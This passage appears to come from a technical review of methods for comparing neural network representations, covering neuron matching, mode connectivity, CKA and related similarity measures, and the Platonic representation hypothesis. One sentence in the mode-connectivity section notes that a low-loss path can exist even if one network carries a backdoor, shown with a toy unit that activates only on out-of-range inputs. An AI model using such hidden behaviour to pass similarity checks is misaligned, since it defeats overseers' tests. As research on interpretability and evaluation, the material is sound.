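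The universal neurons also stand out because they have large weights and are usually inactive but occasionally activate strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single feature. Many have an obvious meaning. Some respond to a particular word, others to a position in the text or to medical writing. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron responded mainly to that letter. Superposition could explain why the other neurons don't match, so researchers have also tried to separate the features before matching them.

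Even universal neurons do not always form unique pairs. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text, and with that many near-duplicates, the choice of partner is largely arbitrary. Models can also have similar kinds of neurons at similar depths without sharing individual neurons. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a particular group of tokens became more common after about the middle layer. Near the final layers, they gave way to neurons that lower such probabilities.

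Nandan and colleagues report that setting all the universal neurons to zero substantially changed the models' predictions, whereas setting all the other neurons to zero changed them very little. If this is right, GPT-2 small can do without about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is surprising enough to need independent confirmation. The effect was also much larger in the first layer than elsewhere. The experiment doesn't test whether matched neurons have matching causal roles.

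### Are the axes themselves shared?

Units could also fail to match because the two networks hold the same representation in rotated coordinates. The axes defined by one network's units would then match the other's no better than random axes would. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) devised a test of this that also works for layers of different sizes.

Their measure gives each layer a total mass of 1, divided equally among its units, and moves the mass of one layer onto the other as cheaply as possible. A unit may split its mass among several partners. If one layer has two units and the other three, for example, each of the two has a mass of ½ to send and each of the three has to receive ⅓. One of the receiving units must therefore take some of its mass from both senders. Let xᵢ and yⱼ be the lists of activations of unit i in one network and unit j in the other, over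 the same inputs. The soft matching distance is

d = √(min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²),

where Pᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from unit i to unit j. For layers of equal size, the best plan is an ordinary one-to-one pairing. A companion score replaces the squared distances with correlations and maximises the total. For A and C, it is half of 0.135, or about 0.07.

Khosla and Williams argue that semi-matching makes wide layers look similar to everything. In their example, two layers of three units each have nothing in common, and a third layer contains copies of all six units. Semi-matching gives each small layer a perfect score against the large one, but soft matching gives each one half, because half of the large layer's units have no counterpart in the small layer.

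To test whether the axes were shared, they gradually rotated the activations of one image classifier and recomputed the score. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, whereas rotation would have made no difference if the original axes were arbitrary. This happened between seeds, between two architectures, and between networks trained on different sets of images. A likely reason is that ReLU gives individual units a special role. The axes therefore match better than chance would predict, but a minority of well-matched units might be enough to produce this result.

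In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) separate the well-matched units from the rest by leaving some mass unmatched. If their method has to match only half of the mass in A and C, it keeps the exact pair of first units and drops the other two. In real networks, someone has to choose what fraction to match. Kapoor and colleagues look for the point at which matching more units suddenly makes the match much worse, but they caution that this may not always give a sensible answer.

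They applied the method to two seeds of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and generated the images that most strongly excited individual units. The images were nearly identical for pairs from the best-matched tenth and clearly different for pairs from the worst-matched tenth. Rotation also lowered the score among the best-matched units, but one would most expect shared axes there. Removing those units and rotating the rest would be a more revealing test of whether the axes are shared beyond an easily matched minority.

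### Matching by weights

Units can be paired by comparing their weights, without running the networks on any data. For networks with one hidden layer, *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one list, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to minimise the total squared distance between paired lists. In deeper networks, reordering one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next, so the pairings in different layers depend on one another.

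One way to check a pairing is to reorder one network's units to match the other's, average the two networks' weights, and see whether the resulting network still works. Without the reordering, it usually doesn't. For example, suppose network A has two units with incoming weights 1 and −1, and network B is A with its units swapped, so its incoming weights are −1 and 1. These average to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Swapping B's units back makes the average identical to A.

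The average is the midpoint of a straight path, (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two networks' full lists of weights and t runs from 0 to 1. If the loss rises along the path, the networks have a barrier between them. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most trained networks of the same design would have no barrier between them after a suitable reordering of their units. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa developed three ways to find such a reordering. One matches activations, one matches weights, and the third learns a reordering that directly lowers the loss of the combined network. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the third works best but requires extra training.

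Using these methods, Ainsworth and colleagues found a path with no barrier between two separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, which they believe was the first such result. Narrower networks, however, could keep a barrier even after matching. They also constructed a case in which reordering the units is not enough to remove the barrier.

The toy networks show two ways averaging can fail. A and B have matching units, but on different scales. Putting B's units in the right order and averaging the weights gives 1.33x for positive inputs and 1.125|x| for negative ones, instead of |x|. Rescaling B's units first would fix this. A and C have a more basic problem. With the units in their original order, the average is 1.5 ReLU(x) + 5, and with C's units swapped, it is always 5. Neither is close to |x|, although both networks compute it exactly for x ≥ −10. Wider layers may help because each unit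 has more potential partners or because spare units make up for bad pairs, but one can't tell which from a low loss at the midpoint.

*Model Merging* also points out that most of these methods align only two networks at a time. With three networks, the pairings may be inconsistent. For example, unit 5 in the first network might match unit 9 in the second, which matches unit 2 in the third, while comparing the first and third networks directly pairs unit 5 with unit 7. Such a disagreement would suggest that at least one match is unreliable.

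### Wider symmetries in transformers

Reordering is too narrow a class of changes for transformers, because other transformations also leave their outputs intact. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) distinguishes four:

| Class | What it does | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorders units | Layers that act on each unit separately |
| Semi-permutation | Also allows limited, weighted mixing of units | Some ReLU and attention components |
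| Orthogonal | Rotates or mirrors the whole space | RMSNorm, which rescales a vector by its overall size |
| Invertible | Applies any invertible matrix | Between linear steps |

The study searched over these wider classes and found straight paths with low or no barriers between separately trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. It also found that "soft" permutations, which mix units to some extent, could improve the combined network's performance.

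This is consistent with the small share of universal neurons in GPT-2, because a combined network can work even when many of its pairs match only loosely, and the rotations of the residual stream don't pair individual coordinates at all. A path found this way is better evidence that the two sets of weights can be made compatible than that each neuron has a counterpart in the other network.

### What does a low-loss path show?

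In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) asked how such paths relate to mechanisms. They define two networks as having similar mechanisms if the same changes to the input leave both networks' predictions unchanged. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by their shape will give the same answer if sand replaces the grass behind the cow, but a classifier that relies on the grass may not. The two may still agree on ordinary photographs, in which cows usually stand on grass.

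Lubana and colleagues argue that two networks with no straight low-loss path between them use dissimilar mechanisms. They found that a network can still rely on a misleading cue after ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new data), and they used the link between paths and mechanisms to design a fine-tuning method that reduces this reliance.

A and C are a counterexample to the argument. Between −10 and 10, replacing x with −x leaves both outputs unchanged, and no other change to the input does. The two networks therefore have similar mechanisms by this definition, yet no reordering of their units gives a straight low-loss path between them. In larger networks, a barrier could also mean that the search missed a suitable reordering or covered too narrow a class of changes to the networks.

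Nor does a low-loss path prove that two networks share a mechanism. Suppose that one adds a third unit to A, so that it computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 5 ReLU(−x − 10).

The new unit outputs 0 for every x ≥ −10. If the original A is given a third unit whose weights are all zero, the two networks have the same shape, and every network on the straight path between them outputs exactly |x| for x ≥ −10. A test on those inputs would therefore show no barrier. But at x = −20, A outputs 20 and the modified network outputs 70. In the same way, a low-loss path could exist between two networks even if one of them has a backdoor.

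## How is the similarity of whole representations measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Researchers can also compare two layers without pairing their units. They run both networks on the same n inputs and record the two representations as tables X and Y, with a row for each input. A formula then turns the two tables into a single number. It usually starts by subtracting each unit's mean activation, so that adding a constant to a unit's activations doesn't change the result.

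### Six measures

Linear regression predicts every unit in X from a weighted sum of the units in Y. The score is the share of X's variance that the best table of weights, B, can explain:

R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²,

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X. An invertible linear change to Y makes no difference, because B can undo it. Changes to X can matter, because units that vary more count for more. Predicting X from Y may therefore give a different score from predicting Y from X.

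Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as highly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The simplest score is the average of these correlations. Invertible linear changes to either layer leave this score unchanged, so a direction in which the activations barely vary counts as much as the main one. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

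The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how close one layer can come to the other by rotation and mirroring alone:

d² = min ‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*.

Here R is any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions. If both tables are scaled so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, d² ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.

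Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares distances between inputs. For each network, one lists how far apart the activations of every pair of inputs are, then measures how well the two lists agree. There are several versions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) uses squared distances, Dˣ and Dʸ, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

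RSA = Σ DˣDʸ / √(Σ(Dˣ)² · Σ(Dʸ)²).

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, does much the same with dot products between inputs. The result can also be written in terms of units:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The last measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the k inputs closest to each input in each network. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. It does not reflect how far away the neighbours are.

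Networks A and C from the first section make a small worked example for CKA, on the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2:

1. Subtract the means. A's units become (−0.75, −0.75, 0.25, 1.25) and (1.25, 0.25, −0.75, −0.75). C's first unit is the same as A's first, and its second becomes (−2, −1, 1, 2).
2. Take the dot product of each unit in A with each unit in C. The results are 2.75, 5, −2.25 and −5, and their squares add up to 62.625.
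3. Do the same within each network. The sums are 25.25 for A and 157.5625 for C.
4. Divide: 62.625 / √(25.25 × 157.5625) ≈ 0.993.

The table gives all six scores for this pair and for A and B.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (R²) | Invertible linear changes to the predicting layer | 1 | 1 |
| CCA | Invertible linear changes to either layer | 1 | 1 |
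| Procrustes (d², 0 is best) | Rotation, mirroring, overall rescaling | 0.013 | 0.036 |
| RSA | Rotation, mirroring, overall rescaling | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| CKA | Rotation, mirroring, overall rescaling | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | Anything that keeps the same neighbours | 1 | 1 |

Regression and CCA give perfect scores because an exact affine map relates each pair. CKA and RSA rate C as closer to A than B is, although B is just A with its units swapped and rescaled. Procrustes rates B as closer. None of the scores shows that C stops computing |x| below −10, because no input is that low. Even adding the input −20 lowers CKA only to 0.93. A difference of this size is hard to interpret, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) complains more generally that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning.

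### Do the scores track what networks do?

CKA became popular largely because it did well on a simple test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different seeds, then checked whether each layer of one network was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. It was 99.3% of the time when they measured similarity with CKA, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 1.4% for the average CCA correlation. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well. The test assumes that layers at the same depth are the most similar, which is plausible but is part of what researchers want to find out. It also checks only whether a measure ranks layers correctly, so it is little help in interpreting a particular score.

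In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes. They deleted principal components (the directions in which activations vary, ordered by how much) from a layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. To see how much useful information was left, they trained a linear classifier on the remaining activations to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the similarity score by more than changing the random seed did.

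In BERT's last layer, CKA did not reach that point until 97% of the components had been removed. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes reached it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. But PWCCA was too sensitive to the seed. It rated the seventh layers of two networks trained from different seeds as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

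CKA reacts so little because it weights each direction by its variance in both layers. Suppose a layer has one direction with variance 100 and fifty with variance 1. Deleting the fifty removes a third of the total variance, but CKA between the old layer and the new one is still 0.9975. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.37, which is much easier to notice. Something similar happens in trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues found that the last hidden layers of two CIFAR-10 classifiers shared only about ten dimensions, one for each class.

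Ding and colleagues then compared many networks and correlated each measure with differences in performance. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that networks with less similar representations always differed more in performance.

| What varied | Performance on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
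| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed of an image classifier | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The third row is encouraging because activations from ordinary sentences gave some indication of how the models would behave on unusual ones. In the last three rows, where whole networks differed only in their seeds, the scores gave almost no indication of this. Ding and colleagues suggest that performance may have varied too little there for any measure to detect. Still, these rows are closest to the case of two separately trained networks.

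A larger benchmark did not find one best measure either. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested 24 measures in six ways on 14 architectures for images, language and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two tests check whether the scores track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three use groups of models deliberately trained in different ways and check whether the scores are higher within a group than between groups. In one of these three, some models were trained on data with a shortcut, an artificial cue that gave away the right answer. The sixth test checks whether the scores fall as the layers being compared get further apart.

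Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images. It is a rarely used measure related to mutual nearest neighbours, and it divides the number of neighbours an input has in both networks by the number it has in at least one. Measures based on neighbours also did well on graphs. Procrustes ranked in the top half throughout. For tracking differences in individual predictions, Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity for images, RSA for graphs, and distance correlation for language. Like RSA, distance correlation compares distances between inputs.

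The averages hide a lot of variation. These are the results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet-18 on a subset of ImageNet:

| Test | CKA, BERT | CKA, ResNet-18 | Jaccard, BERT | Jaccard, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Differences in predicted probabilities | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Training on random labels | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
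| Reliance on a shortcut | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Training on altered inputs | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last show rank correlations. In the other rows, 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly, and a measure no better than chance would score about the share of pairs that come from the same group. The shortcut test comes closest to testing whether two networks use the same mechanism. Both measures separated the image classifiers perfectly, but neither did so for BERT. A measure that works on one kind of network may therefore need to be tested again on another.

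### Changing a score without changing the outputs

The tests so far used networks that training produced. One can also change a score on purpose. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, start with two identical copies of a layer and move some of the activation vectors in one copy. If they move a single input's vector further and further away, CKA approaches

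1/(n − 1) × ‖x‖² / (average ‖x‖²) × √D,

where x is that input's original vector, after subtracting the mean, and D is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary substantially. With 10,000 inputs, a vector of typical length and D = 100, the limit is about 0.001. The other 9,999 inputs are still arranged exactly as before. The network's outputs need not change either, as long as the vector moves in a direction that the next layer's weights ignore.

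A single vector has to move extremely far to have this effect, but a whole class can move much less. Davari and colleagues shifted a whole class in a CIFAR-10 classifier's representations without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA soon fell to almost zero, although the same linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both the original and the shifted representations.

Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its own layers. The original network was 85.9% accurate. A version whose layers all looked alike by CKA was 85.5% accurate, and one whose layers all looked different was 85.4% accurate. In other versions, a chart of the scores formed a picture of a Christmas tree or a goblin, again with little loss of accuracy. They stress that ordinary training may not produce such changes, and say that they don't mean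 to discredit CKA. But they cite Nguyen and colleagues (2022), who found that a few dominant inputs caused high CKA between the later layers of large networks that had not been manipulated.

Copying units is a more ordinary way to change the score, and it need not affect the outputs either. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and we replace one of them with 100 copies, dividing its outgoing weights equally among them. CKA between the old and new layers is only 0.20, because the copied unit now dominates the dot products between inputs. It also dominates the distances, so RSA changes too. Linear regression still gives a perfect score in both directions, because any copy predicts the original and the original predicts every copy.

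Yamins and Nayebi point out that this limits their theorems. If two networks have the same distinct units but different numbers of copies, neither RSA nor CKA is guaranteed to be high. Building on work by Theiss and colleagues (2026), they propose splitting each network's table of similarities between inputs into a core that the task requires and a remainder due to copies and other changes that don't affect the task, then comparing only the cores. In the example above, this would mean counting the copied unit once. In a trained network, near-copies are harder to recognise, and there are several reasonable ways to remove the remainder.

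Yamins and Nayebi also prove that a nearly perfect CKA guarantees a good Procrustes fit, and hence approximate weak alignment. But the CKA must be very close to 1. In the example with fifty deleted directions, it was 0.9975 and the Procrustes fit was still clearly imperfect.

Yamins and Nayebi predict that for networks that perform well on hard tasks, regression should track behaviour better than uncorrected RSA or CKA. Bo and colleagues (2024) had found the opposite, but Yamins and Nayebi reply that many of the networks in that comparison had random filters and performed poorly. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction yet.

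Removing copies may not be enough to make RSA reliable. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that when the inputs have a symmetry, a network can compute the same function with many different arrangements of activations. These range from keeping the features separate to mixing them as much as possible, and RSA gives them different similarity tables. One network can drift between them as training continues. Braun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their linear networks. RSA reliably reflects the function only if some constraint, such as small weights, allows just one similarity table. Even then, two different constraints can give different tables for networks that compute the same function.

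### What would the score be by chance?

Some scores can be high even for unrelated layers, especially linear regression scores computed on few inputs. With three inputs instead of four, the perfect fit between A and C would not have been evidence that they were similar, because two units and a constant can usually reproduce any three values. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and its activation vectors for those inputs are linearly independent, no measure that ignores invertible linear changes can distinguish it from another such layer. For regression, the usual remedy is to fit the map on some inputs and score it on others.

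CKA has a milder form of the problem, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić analyse in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Its chance level grows with the ratio of units to inputs. For two layers of pure noise with d equally variable units each, CKA on n inputs is roughly d/(n + d). With 768 units, that is 0.43 on 1,000 inputs and 0.07 on 10,000. Real layers usually vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, but a wider network can still look more similar merely because it is wider. Debiased versions of CKA reduce this error. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that several studies comparing networks with brains do not report using one. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) finds that recording only a few of a layer's units can cause the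 opposite error by lowering CKA.

For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1), however wide the layers are. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, it is 1%. With one neighbour and four inputs, it is a third, so the perfect scores in the first table are not strong evidence of similarity. The cosine version of RSA can also give a high score to a layer that is mostly noise, because all pairs of inputs end up about equally far apart in it. Such a layer would score 0.82 against network A on the same four inputs.

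Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any of these measures:

1. Compute the score.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that each input in one network is compared with a random input in the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Choose a threshold that few of the scores exceed. With 99 shuffles and a 5% level, it is the 95th of the 100 scores in increasing order, counting the real one.
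4. Set the real score to zero if it is below the threshold. Otherwise, rescale it so that a perfect score is still 1.

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 chances of a high score, which gives deeper networks an unfair advantage. To correct for this, researchers can repeat the search after each shuffle and compare the real best match with the best matches from the shuffled data. When Gröger and colleagues applied these corrections to claims that large models are converging on one representation, most of the apparent convergence in measures such as CKA disappeared, but the agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained.

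Shuffling shows whether two layers are related, but not whether training made them so. Two photographs with similar pixels may have similar activations even in a network with random weights. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones helps to separate this effect from the effect of training. Kornblith and colleagues found that classifiers trained on two different sets of photographs had similar early layers, and that untrained networks were much less similar to them. Davari and colleagues, however, found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network and those of two others, one untrained and one that had memorised random labels. The filters in those layers nonetheless looked very different. A high score between early layers therefore can't be credited to learning without checking how untrained networks score.

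### What does a high score show?

If a score is well above these baselines, the two layers arrange the inputs in a similar way. Inputs that are close together in one tend to be close together in the other or, for regression, a linear map can recover one arrangement from the other. The score does not measure how the later layers use the arrangement. They may depend on small directions that hardly affect the score, as the deletions in BERT suggest, or they may use the same directions differently.

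Network A shows that two networks can match perfectly on these measures and still compute different functions. Changing the sign of the output weight on its second unit makes it compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is simply x. The change leaves its hidden activations the same on every input, so the altered network scores as a perfect match with the original on all six measures. But on the input −3, it outputs −3 instead of the original's 3.

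## Do different architectures arrive at the same representations?

Researchers have applied these measures to hundreds of networks that differ in design, size and training data. The best-known claim from this work comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, a photograph and a sentence are like shadows of the same events, and a good enough model of either recovers the structure of those events.

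### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models, using mutual nearest neighbours on photographs of places. They grouped the models by how well they did on a range of other visual tasks. The best models had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more.

Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that the two models shared, on average, between one and two of each input's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 for any one pair of layers. They leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference. Some of it probably comes from information missing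 from the captions, because more detailed captions gave higher scores.

To explain how models of pictures and text could agree at all, they analyse an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Each model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The best such model gives observations a and b vectors whose dot product is log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If each makes up 10% of all observations and the pair makes up 5% of nearby pairs, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is about 1.6.
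2. Pictures and descriptions stand for the same events, so they occur together equally often.
3. The dot products in the two models are therefore equal up to a constant, which means that a rotation and a shift turn one representation into the other.

Colours seem to fit these assumptions roughly. Huh and colleagues derived a map of colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and it resembled both the map that language models learn from text and the way people perceive colours. Most subjects fit less well. For example, there is no obvious picture for the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

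"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why training might narrow the choice of representations. Fewer representations suit a model that has to do many tasks, which is also the idea behind Yamins and Nayebi's theorems. A larger model is more likely to find the best representation. Networks also favour simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow. Some of the smaller experiments fit these ideas. Nielsen and colleagues' wider networks were more alike, and in Braun and colleagues' linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights singled out one geometry. But comparing existing models cannot separate the three causes, because larger models usually also see more data and learn more tasks.

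### Neighbours or distances?

When Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, they corrected the scores for chance and for the number of layers searched. This table gives the correlation between each similarity score and the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
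| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The widest layers had eight times as many units as there were inputs, which helps explain why the correction to CKA was so large. Although the correlation was 0.45, Gröger and colleagues see no systematic rise in the corrected CKA scores as models grow. The agreement about neighbours, however, kept rising, and it also rose when they compared language models with the larger of several video models.

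Two networks can give an input the same nearest neighbours but place them at different distances. For example, the three nearest neighbours might be at distances 1, 2 and 3 in one network and at 1, 5 and 50 in the other. Gröger and colleagues tested a version of CKA that responds mainly to distances between nearby inputs, and found no agreement after correction. They therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same distances would also have the same neighbours.

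This result is awkward for the idealised argument, which predicts matching distances, but it doesn't refute the argument, because real captions and language models break its assumptions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that mutual nearest neighbours and CKA differ in two ways at once. Mutual nearest neighbours compares small neighbourhoods and ignores distances, while CKA compares whole representations and uses distances. Finding out which difference matters requires comparing both the ordering of inputs and their distances at both scales.

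Some evidence also points to agreement on a larger scale. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped these directions from one model to another, and it also worked for the remaining words. However, the rotation preserves distances between directions that affect the output, so the result can hold even if the activations for pictures and captions are spaced differently.

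### The same sequence of layers

Two models could reach similar final representations by different routes. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared each layer of 24 language models with every layer of the other models. The models came from five companies and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The inputs were 2,048 web texts, and the measure was again mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10.

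In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths were more alike than other layers. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the text's ten nearest neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. Llama's layers 10 and 30 shared none, so the nearest neighbours changed with depth, and in much the same way in both models.

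The ratio of matching layers between two models can change with depth. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32. Their early layers correspond almost one to one, but many of Llama's middle layers correspond to only a few of Mistral's. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs the early layers to parse its input, but that a small model can compress the more abstract work in the middle into fewer layers.

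The pattern also depends on the inputs. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B were similar at all depths on web text, but their later layers were much less alike on prompts containing instructions. When one model was given English passages and another was given German translations of them, the pattern was present but weak. All 24 models predict the next token and probably learned from much of the same web text, so the study's results cannot show whether the task, the data or the design made them alike.

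### Translation without paired examples

If two representations have the same shape, it should be possible to line them up without knowing which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this on text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that a computer can search for similar passages. Their system, vec2vec, received a million vectors from each of two models, but the vectors came from different passages. It carried both sets into a common space and out again, and its training encouraged four things:

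- A translated vector should look like a genuine vector from the target model to another network that tries to tell them apart.
- A vector carried into the common space and back to its own model should return almost unchanged.
- So should a vector translated into the other model and back.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between vectors.

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec by translating the vectors of new passages and looking for the closest match among 8,192 genuine vectors from the target model. When the two models had different backbones (the pretrained networks they were built from), the closest match was the right passage between 82% and 100% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for guessing. Vec2vec uses a flexible nonlinear map, but it had no pairs to memorise, so this is good evidence that the spaces have a similar shape. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns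 the spaces with linear transformations, which are closer to the map that weak alignment requires.

The success rates are more informative than the similarity of the vectors. Translations from one embedding model, Granite, to another, GTE, had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the correct vectors, but a baseline that almost never found the right passage scored 0.85. Evidently most vectors in GTE's space point in roughly the same direction.

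Some of the best results involve models that weren't fully separate. GTE, E5 and Stella all use BERT as a backbone, and matching their vectors without translation worked at least 99% of the time. Nothing would lead separately initialised networks to use the same coordinates, so these models presumably inherited theirs from BERT.

The method also has practical limits. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. For one pair of models, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% when one of the sets was cut from a million vectors to 50,000, and to 1% when it was cut to 10,000. On medical records, which differ a lot from the training passages, the rate for models with different backbones ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, it ranged from 0% to 72%. These vectors are the models' final outputs, so the results don't show whether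 the layers that produced them match.

### Task, data, tokeniser or design?

Two networks may be alike because they do the same task, learned from the same data, split text into tokens in the same way or have similar designs. Separating these causes requires groups of models that differ in only one of them. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, assembled several such groups from a collection of 162 vision models. Their method works as follows:

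1. Run each model on 22,248 photographs of objects and compute how similar every pair of photographs is in its second-to-last layer.
2. Approximate these similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, and two photographs count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions.
3. Pair the dimensions of every two models with the Hungarian algorithm and compare their weights.
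4. Average each dimension's scores over the other 161 models and correct for chance by shuffling the photographs.

The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave about 0.84. Some dimensions therefore recur across many models, but none recurs perfectly. Removing a dimension found in few models worsened the approximation about as much as removing a common one, so the differences between models are not minor.

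Mahner and colleagues scored each dimension of a model by how well it recurs across all 162 models, then averaged these scores for each model. In 64 models trained to classify the same ImageNet pictures, the averages did not differ significantly between architectures. However, architectures can have equal averages without sharing any dimensions. If a collection had equal numbers of two architectures, and each shared its dimensions only with its own kind, both would get the same average score. The result therefore shows that no architecture's dimensions recur unusually well, which is weaker than showing that different architectures learn the same dimensions.

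*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Its main measure was CKNNA, a variant of CKA that focuses on inputs that are close together. Some of the models learn to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Among these, an eSEN model and an EquiformerV2 model, which have different architectures, had more similar representations when trained on the same dataset than two eSEN models trained on different datasets.

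These are the most useful comparisons:

| Models | What they share | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 image classifiers | Task, training data | Architecture | No significant difference in average recurrence |
| 25 ResNet-50 networks | Training data, architecture | Task | Clear differences, with the highest scores for recognising objects and scenes |
| 7 CLIP models | Task, architecture | Training data | Scores closer together than in random groups of seven |
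| eSEN and EquiformerV2 | Task, training data | Architecture | More alike than two eSEN models with different training data |

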